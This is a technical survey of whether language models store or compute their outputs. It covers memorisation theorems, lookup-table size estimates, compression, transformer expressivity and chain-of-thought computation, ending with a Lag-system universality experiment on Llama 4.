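Yetman warns that behaviour alone can't prove which procedure a system follows. In his example, Maha is driving home from work along a memorised route when her partner asks her to collect the children from school. She has never driven to the school from where she is. If she arrives home with the children, she may have used a map, on her phone or in her head. But she may also have tried every possible route, or followed a rule such as "take every right turn" that happens to lead to the school. If she arrives without them, she may still have had a perfect map but found the roads closed.

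More trips would help tell these explanations apart. If the city closes a street, a driver with a map can plan a detour, while one who relies on right turns may get stuck. A driver who tries every route will take much longer in a big city. Such tests can rule out particular explanations, though not every possible one. Yetman uses the same reasoning when he says that experiments like the one on colours make the look-up view highly implausible for the models involved. His warning is best read as a reason not to treat one success as proof, and it applies equally to one failure.

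He also distinguishes acting in line with a rule from acting because one represents it. Maha might turn right by habit, without believing that this leads to the school. Similarly, the claim that language models follow procedures does not require them to represent the rules. A pocket calculator carries digits without containing a statement of how to carry. Conversely, a model could correctly recite the carrying method taught in school without using it.

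### Why a good predictor would do both

A language model can both store facts and follow a procedure to predict the text "Ada Lovelace was born on 10 December 1815 and died on 27 November 1852, at the age of 36". No rule leads from her name to the two dates, so a model that predicts them must have stored them. It can then calculate her age by subtracting 1815 from 1852 to get 37, and taking off 1 because she died before her birthday that year. Without this calculation, the model would need to store every person's age separately.

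The basic case for the mixed view is that ordinary text contains many facts that have to be stored, such as dates, and many that can be computed from them, such as ages. A predictor with limited storage does best if it stores the dates and computes the ages. A model might also store Lovelace's age, because many texts mention it, but it would gain less from storing the age of someone obscure.

The argument assumes that a model benefits from storing things that occur only once or twice in the training data. This is not obvious, because statisticians traditionally warn that fitting odd cases may make a model do worse on new data.

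### When single examples are worth storing

Feldman explains why storing odd cases can help. He treats data as a mixture of many kinds, such as photographs of different bird species from different angles. In a long-tailed mixture, most kinds are rare, but the rare kinds together make up a large share of the data. He assumes that for many kinds, a learner can't work out the right answer without seeing an example of that kind.

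Suppose a learner gets 1,000 examples. Common kinds of example make up 80 percent of the data. Another 10 percent consists of 100 uncommon kinds, each with a frequency of 1 in 1,000, and the last 10 percent consists of 100,000 very rare kinds, each with a frequency of 1 in a million. On average, about 37 uncommon kinds and 100 very rare ones will turn up exactly once. Storing the 37 uncommon examples gives the right answer for 3.7 percent of future cases, while storing the 100 very rare ones adds only 0.01 percent. But the learner has seen each of the 137 kinds just once and can't tell which are which, so it has to store them all to get the 3.7 percent.

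Feldman's theorem makes this precise. In the simplest version, where all labels are correct, it implies that

expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ₁ × (expected number of once-seen examples that the learner gets wrong)

where τ₁ is the average frequency of a kind, given that it turned up exactly once. In the bird example, τ₁ is about 0.00027. The proof rests on the fact that the labels give no information about how frequent the kinds are. If the learner gets a once-seen kind wrong, it will go on getting it wrong whenever that kind comes up, which adds τ₁ to the expected error.

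Feldman also works out a case with 50,000 examples and 50,000 kinds, where the second most common kind is half as frequent as the most common, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. Word frequencies roughly follow this pattern, known as Zipf's law. About 17 percent of the examples are the only ones of their kind, and τ₁ is about 0.47/50,000. Getting all of these examples wrong would add about 8 percentage points to the error, or about 7 for a learner that guesses among ten possible answers. This is a large increase, since the best possible error in this case is about 15 percent.

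Feldman counts a label as memorised if the learner is likely to give it only when that example is in the training data. A learner that has the school method of addition can add 478 and 256 without having seen that sum, so the answer isn't memorised in this sense. The theorem therefore gives a reason to memorise an answer only when the rest of the data doesn't determine it. That covers birth dates but not sums, as the mixed view requires.

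Image classifiers provide some evidence. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang looked for memorised examples in several image collections. Removing these examples from the training data significantly lowered accuracy on new images. They also found many pairs of unusual, similar-looking training and test images where the network did much worse on the test image if it hadn't seen the training image. So a memorised case can help with new cases, but only similar ones, as the retrieval view would predict.

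Language models don't memorise every continuation they see once. In Izzo's comparison, a model gave almost no probability to the only text that followed "there are some pretty serious challenges, like" in its training data. This is consistent with Feldman's argument, which supports storing a label only if it is the most likely answer for other cases of the same kind. Lovelace's date of birth meets that condition because it stays the same, but the next person to write the phrase about challenges will probably continue it differently.

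### Storing whole examples

A learner may have to store much more than labels. Brown, Bun and colleagues study a simple version of next-token prediction in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (2020). Each of many sources has its own string of d random bits. A training example consists of a source's number, the beginning of its string up to a random point, and the next bit. In the test, the model gets a source's number and the beginning of its string, usually cut off at a different point than in training, and has to predict the next bit.

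If there are as many examples as sources, about 37 percent of the sources appear exactly once. For each of these, the learner has seen one stretch of the string and may be tested on any bit in it, so it must store nearly the whole stretch. With strings of 1,000 bits, a training example contains about 500 bits on average. Brown and colleagues' bound implies that, for a single source, a learner must store about 430 bits to come within one percentage point of the best possible accuracy.

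They also consider examples in which some bits are wrong. A learner can't tell from a single example which bits are wrong, so it has to store the errors too. This could explain why language models sometimes memorise details, such as phone numbers, that don't help predict other text. In a related task, the researchers trained simple classifiers on examples that each appeared once, then recovered over 97 percent of the bits of those examples, on average, only by querying the classifiers.

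With enough examples, no source turns up only once, which can reduce the need to store examples, and for some tasks a much smaller model is then sufficient. Brown and colleagues also assume that the string of one source gives no information about the others, which they call a significant simplification for natural language. This assumption is reasonable for the birth dates of obscure people, but not for grammar or arithmetic, where one text provides a lot of information about others. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), notes that the analysis also assumes extreme cases in which examples seen only once play a central role. The results apply only to learners that come close to the best possible accuracy, and a language model too small to store rare facts may simply get them wrong.

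### From stored cases to general rules

The AI researcher Lawrence Chan doubts that storage and rules are as separate as the mixed view so far suggests. In *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* (2025), a reply to a study of how language models fail at long puzzles, he objects to the assumption that a system either truly generalises or purely memorises. He writes that "generalization can be the limit of memorization". A learner with limited computing power might first memorise single cases, then pick up shallow rules of thumb, and finally arrive at deeper rules that work more widely.

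Chan points out that people also rely on rules of thumb. They can catch a ball without solving the equations of its flight, and most mathematicians work by intuition instead of writing formal proofs. He thinks the useful question is how well a model's rules of thumb carry over to the tasks we care about.

Addition partly supports this view but also shows what it omits. A window table for sums becomes more accurate in steps as it covers more columns, and there is no point at which it suddenly begins to add.

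But a device that uses the 200 rows of the school method and can follow a carry across only two columns gives exactly the same answers as the window table that covers three columns. The two generalise equally well, even though the table looks up digits and the device carries them. An engineer could extend the device by letting it repeat the same step more often, but would have to add new rows to the table. So Chan is right that generalisation comes in degrees, but a system's place on his scale doesn't determine its procedure.

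The mixed view has its own weakness, because almost any result fits the claim that a model may either memorise or compute. Yetman says he has no systematic account of when models use representations and when they use something else. To make the view testable, its proponents have to specify in advance which inputs a model handles by memorising and which by computing. For example, they could predict that removing every mention of a person from the training data will destroy the model's knowledge of their birth date, but that removing a particular sum will not change the model's answer to it.

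The table below compares this view with the others. It gives each in a strong form, which few people hold without qualification.

| | Finite table | Retrieval | Procedure | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | A finite list could give the same outputs as the model | The model finds similar stored cases and returns or blends their outputs | The model works out its outputs by steps that also apply to cases it has not stored | The model stores what has no rule and computes some of what has one |
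| Extension or procedure | Extension | Procedure | Procedure | Procedure |
| Size | The list can be far larger than the model | The stored cases must fit in the weights, and covering more kinds of input takes more room | A small set of steps can cover a huge number of inputs | The room needed grows with the number of facts, but much less with the number of sums |
| Mechanism | No prediction | Stored cases and a way to measure similarity | Intermediate results, such as a carry, that later steps use | Both, often within a single answer |
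| New inputs | No prediction, since the list has a row for every input that fits in the context window | Correct if similar cases have the same answer, and otherwise wrong in ways that match a stored case | Correct wherever the steps apply, until the model runs out of room or steps | Correct where the model has learned a rule, unreliable for rare facts |

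## How large the table would be, and what compression shows

A whole-input table needs a row for every input, so its size can be calculated from a model's published vocabulary size and context length. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a context window of 1,024. Any token can appear in any position, so there are 50,257^1,024 full-length inputs. The base-10 logarithm of 50,257 is about 4.7012, and multiplying it by 1,024 gives about 4,814, so the table has about 10^4814 rows. Shorter inputs add only about one row for every 50,000. If each row stores a 16-bit probability for every token, the table takes up about 10^4820 bits.

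The models themselves are tiny in comparison:

| | GPT-2 (largest version, 2019) | Meta's Llama 3.1 (largest version, 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 50,257 | 128,256 |
| Context window | 1,024 | 131,072 |
| Full-length inputs | about 10^4814 | about 10^669,500 |
| Parameters | 1.56 billion | 405 billion |
| Bits in the weights, at 16 per parameter | 2.5 × 10^10 | 6.5 × 10^12 |

Sloan (2025), in *What's the smallest possible LLM?*, does the same calculation for a vocabulary of 65,000 tokens and a context window of 200,000 tokens, which are rough guesses at the figures for Anthropic's Claude 3.7. That table would need more than 10^962,000 bits.

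Most of these rows are for gibberish, but even without them the table would be too large to store. English carries roughly one bit of information per character, or about five bits per word, so each further word multiplies the number of plausible texts by about 2^5, or 32. GPT-2's window holds about 750 words, which gives 2^3,750, or about 10^1129, plausible texts, compared with about 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

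### What a given number of bits can express

Weights with B bits have 2^B possible settings. For a fixed network design, each setting gives one function from inputs to outputs, so the network can express at most 2^B functions. Suppose a very small network has three bits of weights and answers yes or no to strings of three tokens, each *a* or *b*. There are 8 possible inputs and therefore 2^8 = 256 possible tables. The weights have only 2^3 = 8 settings, so there are at least 248 tables the network cannot express.

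Even if each row lists only the most likely next token, there are about 2^(10^4815) possible tables for GPT-2. Its weights can express at most 2^(2.5 × 10^10) of them, so a table picked at random has practically no chance of being one that GPT-2 could express. GPT-2's actual table must be extremely compressible, because the weights and a short program that runs the network describe every row in about 25 billion bits.

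This proves that GPT-2 doesn't store its table row by row. It also rules out some much smaller tables. A table listing only the most likely next token after each possible pair of tokens would have 2.5 billion rows of almost 16 bits each, or 39 billion bits, which is more than GPT-2's weights contain. The largest Llama 3.1 model has room for such a table for pairs of tokens, but not triples.

We can't infer from the calculation what GPT-2 does instead of storing the table. There are about 10^301 strings of 1,000 letters in which each letter is *a* or *b*. In one table, the entry for a string is "yes" if the last letter is *b*, and in another it is "yes" if the number of *b*'s is odd. Both tables have about 10^301 rows, and a program of a few lines can generate either, but only the first table's entries can be worked out from the last few letters alone. The calculation is also consistent with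 the view that language models retrieve similar cases, because a store of cases and a measure of similarity are another short description of a very long table.

### How long a stored conversation could last

The same arithmetic applies to Block's conversation machine. In a Turing test, a judge talks to a machine or a person and tries to tell which it is. Shieber calculates how long Block's machine could pass this test if only the laws of physics limited its storage. People speak about 200 words a minute, which at five bits per word is 16.7 bits per second. Each second therefore multiplies the number of possible conversations by 2^16.7, or about 100,000. If the machine needs at least one bit for each conversation, the longest test it can pass, in seconds, is the base-2 logarithm of its capacity in bits, divided by 16.7.

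| Store | Longest test |
|---|---|
| As large as the universe, with one bit in every cube whose sides are about 10^-35 metres | 36.6 seconds |
| The same, in a universe ten times as old | 37.2 seconds |
| The same density, but small enough for a signal to reach the edge and return during the test | 26.9 seconds |
| One mile in radius, with a trillion bits per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

In the third row, the store has a radius of about 13.5 light-seconds. Anything stored further out would arrive after the test was over, so this limit doesn't depend on the size of the universe. *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (Shieber, 2015) sums up the result as a limit of "no more than a few seconds, which is no Turing Test at all".

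The exact figures depend on the assumptions, but the conclusion hardly does. If the judge typed 40 words a minute instead of speaking 200, the universe-sized store would last five times as long, but that is still only about three minutes of Block's hour-long test. The estimate also understates the table's size, because it counts only typical English, whereas a judge may type anything.

### Whether size is a difference in kind

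The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) that the difference between exponential and polynomial growth matters to philosophy. A quantity that grows like 2^n is exponential, and one that stays below some fixed power of n, such as n^3, is polynomial. Block's machine shows that some program could in principle pass a test of any fixed length. Anyone who thinks that machines could never converse like people must therefore be making a claim about resources, for example that the size of every program able to do it grows exponentially with the length of the conversation.

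Doubling GPT-2's window to 2,048 tokens would square the number of rows in the table, to about 10^9628. But the network would need only 1,024 more position vectors of 1,600 numbers each, about 0.1 percent more parameters, although it would also need further training to use them well.

The best reply is that size is a practical matter, not a difference in kind. If looking up a row takes no intelligence in a table of 100 rows, it takes none in a table of 10^4814 rows, and a program isn't intelligent just because it is short. The distinction between exponential and polynomial growth also applies only to inputs that get longer without limit, and GPT-2's window has a fixed size. At modest lengths the distinction can mislead, since 2^n is smaller than n^100 for every n from 2 to 990.

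This reply is right about definitions, but whether GPT-2 looks up its answers is a question about a particular physical machine, and the machine's size is excellent evidence for answering it. How a system's size grows with input length is also evidence, because a system that handles much longer inputs with hardly any more bits must reuse the same bits for a vast number of inputs, whether by rule or by similarity to stored cases.

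### How much a model can store

Sixteen bits per parameter is only an upper limit on storage, since training may not be able to use all of them. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much small transformers can memorise. Models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters were trained on sequences of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Random tokens give no information about one another, so a model can predict them better than chance only in sequences it has memorised.

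A token chosen at random from 2,048 carries 11 bits, so a sequence of 64 tokens carries 704. Suppose a trained model gives every token in a sequence a probability of 1/2. One bit of uncertainty per token remains, 64 bits in total, so the model has memorised the other 640. Morris and colleagues added up the memorised bits over the whole dataset and repeated the experiment with larger and larger datasets. The total rose at first and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 sequences.

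Switching from 16-bit to 32-bit arithmetic raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra digits stored nothing. These figures are lower bounds, because training may miss settings of the weights that would store more. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li had earlier estimated about 2 bits per parameter.

Going from 20 million parameters to hundreds of billions is a large extrapolation. The team checked its results indirectly on models with 124 million and 1.56 billion parameters by predicting how well a model's training passages could be distinguished from other text. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, predictions of 0.55 and 0.95 were correct to within 0.03. Where the prediction was 0.75, the results were 0.66 and 0.71. The method therefore works roughly for these larger models, but the test did not measure their capacity directly.

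If 3.6 bits per parameter holds for larger models, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model can store about 29 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Its training text had 15 trillion tokens, which leaves about 0.002 bits for each. Even if ideal compression reduced the text to 4 bits per token, the model could store only about one token in 2,000.

This is compatible with what Carlini and colleagues found, that a 6-billion-parameter model had memorised at least 1 percent of the Pile. The Pile is a much smaller collection, and 1 percent of its 825 gigabytes is about 8 billion characters. Storing them at one bit per character would take 8 billion bits, which is less than the model's estimated capacity of about 22 billion. A model can recite some books in full even if almost none of the rest of its training data would fit in its parameters.

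Morris and colleagues also trained models on web text with duplicates removed. With small datasets, the models memorised the training data. Their predictions of new text began to improve only when the dataset contained more information than the model could store, and memorisation of individual passages then declined. The team theorises that this happens because a model with no storage left has to share information between passages. With the largest datasets, the models completed passages from the training data no more often than passages outside it, so these completions showed no sign of recall. This supports the earlier argument that limited storage favours general patterns, though the patterns in a good window table would also count as general.

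### Trading space for time

A program can often save time by using more space. For example, it can store the squares of the numbers from 1 to 10 instead of calculating them each time. Sloan notes that video game programmers often did this, especially in the early days.

*Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* examines the limits of this trade for language models. If the number of parameters may grow exponentially with the length of the text, a model can store a tree of all prefixes, with the next-token probabilities at each branch. It can then look up any probability in time proportional to the prefix's length. This works for every distribution, including uncomputable ones. If running time is unlimited instead, one short program is enough for any computable distribution. Standard language models fall between these extremes, since their storage and running time grow at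 most polynomially.

Complexity theorists call stored information of this kind advice. It may depend on the length of the input but not on the input itself. Equivalently, each input length can have its own circuit of logic gates, which is why they call this non-uniform computation. A trained model with a fixed window resembles one such circuit. Its weights are the advice, and finding them may have taken any amount of computation.

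A little advice can do what no program can. For the earlier distribution based on the halting problem, one bit of advice per length is enough. For other distributions, even a great deal of advice doesn't seem to help. *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* constructs one from logical formulas such as

(A1 or not A2 or A3) and (A1 or not A4)

where each variable is true (1) or false (0). The values 1101 make this formula true. Each text in the distribution is a formula followed by values that make it true, and longer texts have less weight. A program can check a text quickly by putting in the values. Predicting the next token is much harder. Take any formula F and form the new formula "not A0, or F", where A0 is a variable that doesn't occur in F. The new formula always has solutions with A0 false, but it has one with A0 true only if F has a solution. So if the value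 of A0 comes first, the probability that the next token is 1 is above zero exactly when F has a solution. Every known method for finding this out takes exponential time on the hardest formulas.

Most complexity theorists believe that no polynomial amount of advice makes this problem easy. If they are right, no model whose parameters and running time grow polynomially can give this distribution's next-token probabilities, even to within a constant factor. More training data can't change this, since the result covers every setting of the weights. But the result concerns the hardest formulas as their length grows, and the paper leaves open whether most distributions that are easy to check are like this one. People can't solve such formulas quickly either, so the result isn't evidence that language models only retrieve.

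The paper compares four kinds of model, each of which gives up something different:

| Kind of model | Compact parameters | Quick to score a text | Quick to generate a text | Sets of texts it can produce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard next-token model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Some, but not all, of those that a fast program can recognise |
| Energy-based model | Yes | Yes | No | All that a fast program can recognise |
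| Next-token model with hidden intermediate text | Yes | No | Yes | All for which a fast program can check a short proof that a text belongs |
| Lookup table | No | Yes | Yes | Any |

*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* proves a related result from the weaker assumption that P is not equal to NP, meaning that some problems whose solutions are quick to check are not quick to solve. Under this assumption, filtering the output of a fast next-token model with a fast yes-or-no test can yield a distribution that no fast next-token model can match, because none produces exactly the texts that pass the test.

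### Easy as a whole, hard token by token

The distribution of formulas is easy to check but not necessarily easy to sample. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) describes a distribution that is easy to check and to sample. Each text has the form "The prime factors of m are p × q", where p and q are large random primes and m is their product. A program can generate such a text quickly by choosing the primes and multiplying them before it writes anything. A next-token model has to write m first and then find the factors from m alone, and no fast method for this is known.

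Suppose that every fast algorithm fails to factor the product of two primes at least 99 percent of the time once the primes are large enough. Cao and Vempala show that the output of any fast next-token model then differs almost completely from the correct distribution when the texts are long. Storing the answers in a table would be impractical, because there are about 4 × 10^97 primes with 100 digits, and a table of their products would need almost 10^195 rows. If the factors came before the product in the text, most of the difficulty would disappear, because the model would only have to multiply.

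Some distributions are also easy to compute token by token, but their most likely text is hard to find. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* gives an example in which a model writes random values for the variables of a fixed formula. If the values make the formula true, the model stops. Otherwise it adds one of two extra tokens, each with probability 1/2, and then stops. Computing each next-token probability and sampling a text are both easy. But each text with a solution is twice as likely as any text without one, so if the formula has a solution, finding the most likely text also solves the formula.

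For a Markov chain with few states, a standard method finds the most likely text quickly by tracking the most likely path to each state. Zekri and colleagues showed that a language model is also a Markov chain, so in principle the method applies to GPT-2, but it would have to track 10^4814 states.

### Prediction as compression

A model that predicts text well can also compress it, by giving short codes to likely texts. The standard method, arithmetic coding, puts all texts in alphabetical order and gives each a section of the line from 0 to 1 that is as long as its probability. Under the two-token rule at the start of this report, the text aa has probability 1/24, and its section runs from 15/24 to 16/24. The code is the section's midpoint written in binary and cut off after enough digits to identify the section. The midpoint is 31/48, or 0.101001... in binary, so the code for aa is 101001.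 The text ab is half as likely, so its code, 1011100, is one digit longer. A text with probability p gets a code of at most log₂(1/p) + 2 bits.

The code preserves order, since aa comes before ab and 101001 comes before 1011100. Mazor and colleagues call such compression monotone, and they prove that it is equivalent to next-token prediction to within 2 bits for a whole text, however long. If a fast model's expected loss on whole texts is within δ bits of the best possible, one can build a fast monotone compressor whose average code length is within δ + 2 bits of the best possible. Conversely, a fast monotone compressor within δ bits of the best possible yields a next-token model that is equally close.

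Decoding random bits as if they were a code turns a compressor into a predictor. A text with a 10-bit code then comes up with probability at least 1/2^10, the chance that the random bits begin with its code. Texts that share a prefix are next to each other in alphabetical order. If the compressor preserves this order, the bit strings that decode to them are also next to each other. A program can find the two ends of this stretch by binary search, and the length of the stretch gives the probability of the prefix. The probability of a next token is the probability of the prefix with that token added, divided by the probability of the prefix alone.

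Recovering a text exactly from a language model requires both the model's weights and the text's code. At 4 bits per token, the codes for 15 trillion tokens take up 7.5 terabytes, while the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take up 16 gigabytes. Nearly all the information about particular passages is therefore in the codes, which nobody keeps after training. This counts against treating the model as a compressed copy of its training text, as Chiang does when he compares it to a blurry JPEG. So does the model's ability to compress texts written after it was trained. Because the length of a code depends only on the probabilities, two models that assign the same probabilities compress equally well, even if one looks them up and the other computes them.

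A method that doesn't preserve order can compress much better than any fast next-token model. Mazor and colleagues show this with a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer one that no fast program can distinguish from random bits. Such generators exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Cryptographers widely assume that one-way functions exist.

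Suppose each text consists of 2,000 bits from the generator followed by the 1,000-bit seed that produced them. A compressor can store only the seed and recreate the rest, so it needs 1,000 bits, the fewest possible. A next-token model has to predict the generator's output first and can hardly do better than guess each bit, so it needs about 2,000 bits for that part alone. If the seed came first, the model would have to guess only the seed's 1,000 bits and could compute the other 2,000 by running the generator.

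## What a transformer can compute in one pass and in a loop

A language model is far too small to hold a whole-input table, so it has to use the same weights for a vast number of inputs. Its computations with those weights are limited by how many operations it can carry out one after another. In a single pass, which produces one token, the number of layers sets this limit, whether the prefix has ten tokens or ten thousand. If the model writes text and reads it back, the limit grows with the length of the text it writes.

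### One pass

Suppose someone puts a ball under one of five cups and then keeps swapping two cups at a time. There are ten possible swaps, so a transition table for following the ball has 5 × 10 = 50 rows. Each step needs the result of the previous one. A transformer that handled one swap per layer could not follow the ball if there were more swaps than layers.

A network can do this faster by combining neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on. This works because two swaps in a row amount to a single rearrangement of the cups, and so do two rearrangements in a row. Ten rounds are enough for 1,024 swaps, and 17 for 131,072, the number of tokens in Llama 3.1's context window. But the number of rounds grows with the number of swaps, and a trained transformer can't add layers for a longer input.

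Addition needs only a fixed number of rounds, although it looks just as sequential because a carry can travel across many columns. A carry passes only through columns whose digits add up to 9. To tell whether a column receives a carry, a transformer can find the nearest column to its right whose digits don't add up to 9, and check whether they add up to 10 or more. Attention can do this search for every column at the same time, so the transformer doesn't need one layer per column.

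William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal made the limit precise in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) by comparing transformers with circuits of threshold gates, each of which outputs 1 if at least a certain number of its inputs are 1. The paper considers transformers with a fixed number of layers whose arithmetic uses a number of digits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. For each input length, some threshold circuit computes the same function as the transformer. The number of gates grows polynomially with the length, but the depth, which is the longest chain of gates from input to output, stays the same. This is because a transformer mostly multiplies pairs of numbers and adds up the products, and threshold gates can add up many products in a fixed number of steps.

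Complexity theorists call the class of problems that such circuits can solve TC0. It includes addition, multiplication, sorting and parity. Most theorists believe that it does not include the game with five cups or working out whether a deeply nested logical formula is true, but nobody has proved this. Counting the swaps is enough for two cups, but with more cups the order of the swaps matters too. Mathematicians know shortcuts for three and four cups, but these don't work for five.

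If the theorists are right, no transformer can follow the ball in one pass through every sequence of swaps, whatever its weights. But the theorem concerns inputs of unlimited length, so it doesn't rule out an actual model doing this for any sequence that fits in its context window. Combining swaps in pairs suggests that a few dozen layers could be enough.

### Writing text and judging it

The circuit bound rules out some problems but doesn't determine exactly which next-token distributions a transformer can produce. Yang and colleagues determine this for simplified transformers. In the main type they study, attention is "hard", so each position takes information from a single earlier position, the most recent of the best matches. The network has no other information about positions. They prove that these transformers can produce exactly the next-token distributions that counter-free deterministic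 automata can.

An automaton is counter-free if there is a number k such that reading any string k times in a row always leads to the same state as reading it k + 1 times. The automaton for carrying digits has this property with k = 1. If a block of columns contains one whose digits don't add up to 9, the last such column determines the carry, so reading the block again changes nothing. If every column adds up to 9, the carry doesn't change. The automaton for parity lacks this property because each additional *b* switches its state. A hard-attention transformer can therefore keep track of a carry but not of parity.

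The result about parity is consistent with parity being in TC0, because threshold gates can count, while hard attention reads from one position and can't add up values from many. The result therefore applies to transformers with hard attention, not to all transformers.

Yang and colleagues also consider softmax attention, which spreads its weight over many positions as real models do, but with fixed precision and again without information about positions. Earlier work had shown that such a transformer, when it classifies complete strings, matches a logic that can only express whether something has occurred before. It is weaker than a transformer with hard attention because it can detect that some column to the right produced a carry, but can't always find the nearest column that matters.

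The same transformer can do more when it writes text than when it classifies it. Consider the strings ab, abab, ababab and so on. To write one, the model needs only the last token. After *a* it writes *b*, and after *b* it writes *a* or stops. To recognise a finished string in one pass, it would have to check that no two *a*'s appear in a row. It can't do this, because it always gives the same answer for a string and for that string with one letter doubled. When the model writes, it runs once per token, and each run handles one pair of neighbours. The gain is small, however. If the repeated unit is aab, the transformer can neither write the strings nor recognise them.

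There is a similar difference in the probabilities that models can assign. A hard-attention transformer that reads a whole string and outputs a single number for it can produce only finitely many different numbers, so it can't give the strings *a*, *aa*, *aaa* and so on the probabilities 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. A next-token model can do this by giving *a* a probability of 1/2 at every step, because a string's probability is the product of the probabilities at each step.

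In another type of transformer, only attention has unlimited precision. With k layers, it can recognise strings with k alternating blocks of *a*'s and *b*'s (aaabba has three) but not k + 1. If it only has to predict which tokens may come next, it can handle k + 2 blocks but not k + 3. Yang and colleagues explain the two extra blocks by the same difference between writing and judging.

### Writing down intermediate steps

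A chain of thought makes the five-cup game easy. The model writes the ball's position after every swap, so each pass needs only the last position it wrote and the next swap. Each pass therefore needs only one row of the 50-row table, however many swaps there are.

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much such steps add in general. If the number of steps can grow linearly with the input length, a transformer can run any finite automaton. If it can grow polynomially, the transformer can solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time. It can solve all of these because it can simulate a Turing machine, and no others because polynomially many passes, each taking polynomial time, still take polynomial time in total.

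A Turing machine overwrites the cells of its tape, but a language model can only add text at the end. The chain of thought therefore serves as a log of the machine's steps, with one entry per step. To read a cell, the model uses attention to find the most recent entry that changed that cell.

Turing machines are slow because the head has to travel to each cell it needs. Sorting 1,000 items takes an ordinary computer on the order of 10,000 steps, but the same method could take a Turing machine about ten million. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (Li, Svete and colleagues, 2026) avoids this delay by simulating an idealised computer that can go directly to any address in its memory. Each entry in the log holds an address and the value now stored there, and attention can go directly to the latest entry for any address.

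In their first design, an instruction that handles numbers of w binary digits uses on the order of w² tokens, or w tokens if the program doesn't multiply or divide. Little improvement is possible beyond this, because just writing a w-digit number uses on the order of w tokens. Transformers can therefore follow textbook algorithms at close to their textbook speed. However, this design needs a wider network for longer inputs. Two other designs keep the width fixed but need more digits of precision. One passes vectors instead of tokens from step to step, and the other adds a recurrent layer, which updates a running state as it reads.

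*The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (Magen, Joshi and Vardi, 2026) shows that the part repeated in the loop can be far simpler than a transformer: a single artificial neuron, with only the tokens 0 and 1. The neuron multiplies each token by a weight that depends on the token's distance from the end of the text, adds up the products, and writes 1 if the sum is at least zero and 0 otherwise. In a loop, it can simulate any circuit of threshold gates by writing the gates' outputs one after another.

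The obstacle is that pairs of gates equally far apart in the text have to share a weight. Magen and colleagues solve this by choosing positions such as 1, 2, 5 and 7, where every pair is a different distance apart. For a circuit with n inputs and s gates, the neuron needs on the order of ns + s² weights and s² steps. With 100 inputs and 1,000 gates, that is about 1.1 million weights and a million steps, apart from constant factors. Circuits can reproduce a limited run of a Turing machine, so the neuron can too, but a longer input needs a larger circuit and therefore a neuron with more weights.

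### A universal machine made of 1,857 rules

In all these proofs, mathematicians choose the weights. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) instead examines what existing models can do with the weights they have. It uses a Lag system, a simple kind of computer that the logician Hao Wang described in 1963. A Lag system consists of a string and a finite list of rules. At each step, it reads the first few symbols of the string, finds the matching rule, adds that rule's output to the end of the string and deletes the first symbol.

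Three kinds of rule are enough to move a marker through a string. In this example, a capital letter marks the current position, and each rule reads two symbols. If both are lowercase, the system adds the first to the end of the string unchanged. If the second is a capital, the system adds the first as a capital. If the first is a capital, the system adds that letter in lowercase.

| Step | String | Symbols read | Symbol added |
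|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | abCd | a, b | a |
| 2 | bCda | b, C | B |
| 3 | CdaB | C, d | c |
| Result | daBc | | |

If we think of the string as a circle, the marker has moved one place to the left, from c to b. When a Lag system simulates a Turing machine, each symbol represents a cell of the tape. The symbol also includes any marker needed to move the head and, if the head is at that cell, the machine's state.

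Moving right is much harder, because a rule can only change a symbol in response to its right-hand neighbour. Information about a move to the right therefore has to travel the long way round the circle. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, which introduced the method with a slightly larger set of rules, shows that for a string of n symbols, a step to the left takes 2n rule applications, while moving the marker one place to the right takes n(n − 1)² + n + 1. With 1,000 symbols, that is 2,000 applications to move left and about a billion to move right.

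Lewandowski and colleagues start from a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols. Its translation into a Lag system has 249 symbols and 1,857 rules, each of which reads two symbols. All but 14 rules add one symbol, which keeps the string the same length. The other 14 add two, and without them the system could never use more memory than its input takes up.

To run this system on a language model, a simple outer program repeats four steps:

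1. It takes the next two symbols from the string and puts a fixed prompt in front of them.
2. The model writes one or two symbols and then a stop signal.
3. The program discards the stop signal and adds the symbols to the end of the string.
4. It moves forward by one symbol.

The proof is a short induction. Suppose the model gives the right output for all 1,857 rules. If its string matches the Lag system's string at one step, it also matches at the next, because every step applies one of those rules. The two strings therefore match at every step, on every input. Finitely many tests normally can't establish what a system does on infinitely many inputs, but they can here because each step presents the model with one of only 1,857 cases.

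The team tested one of Meta's Llama 4 models, always choosing the most likely token and fixing all random seeds. An automated search revised the prompt, using feedback on the rules the model had got wrong, until the model applied every rule correctly. The team had done the same with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, but outsiders could no longer check that result after Google retired the model.

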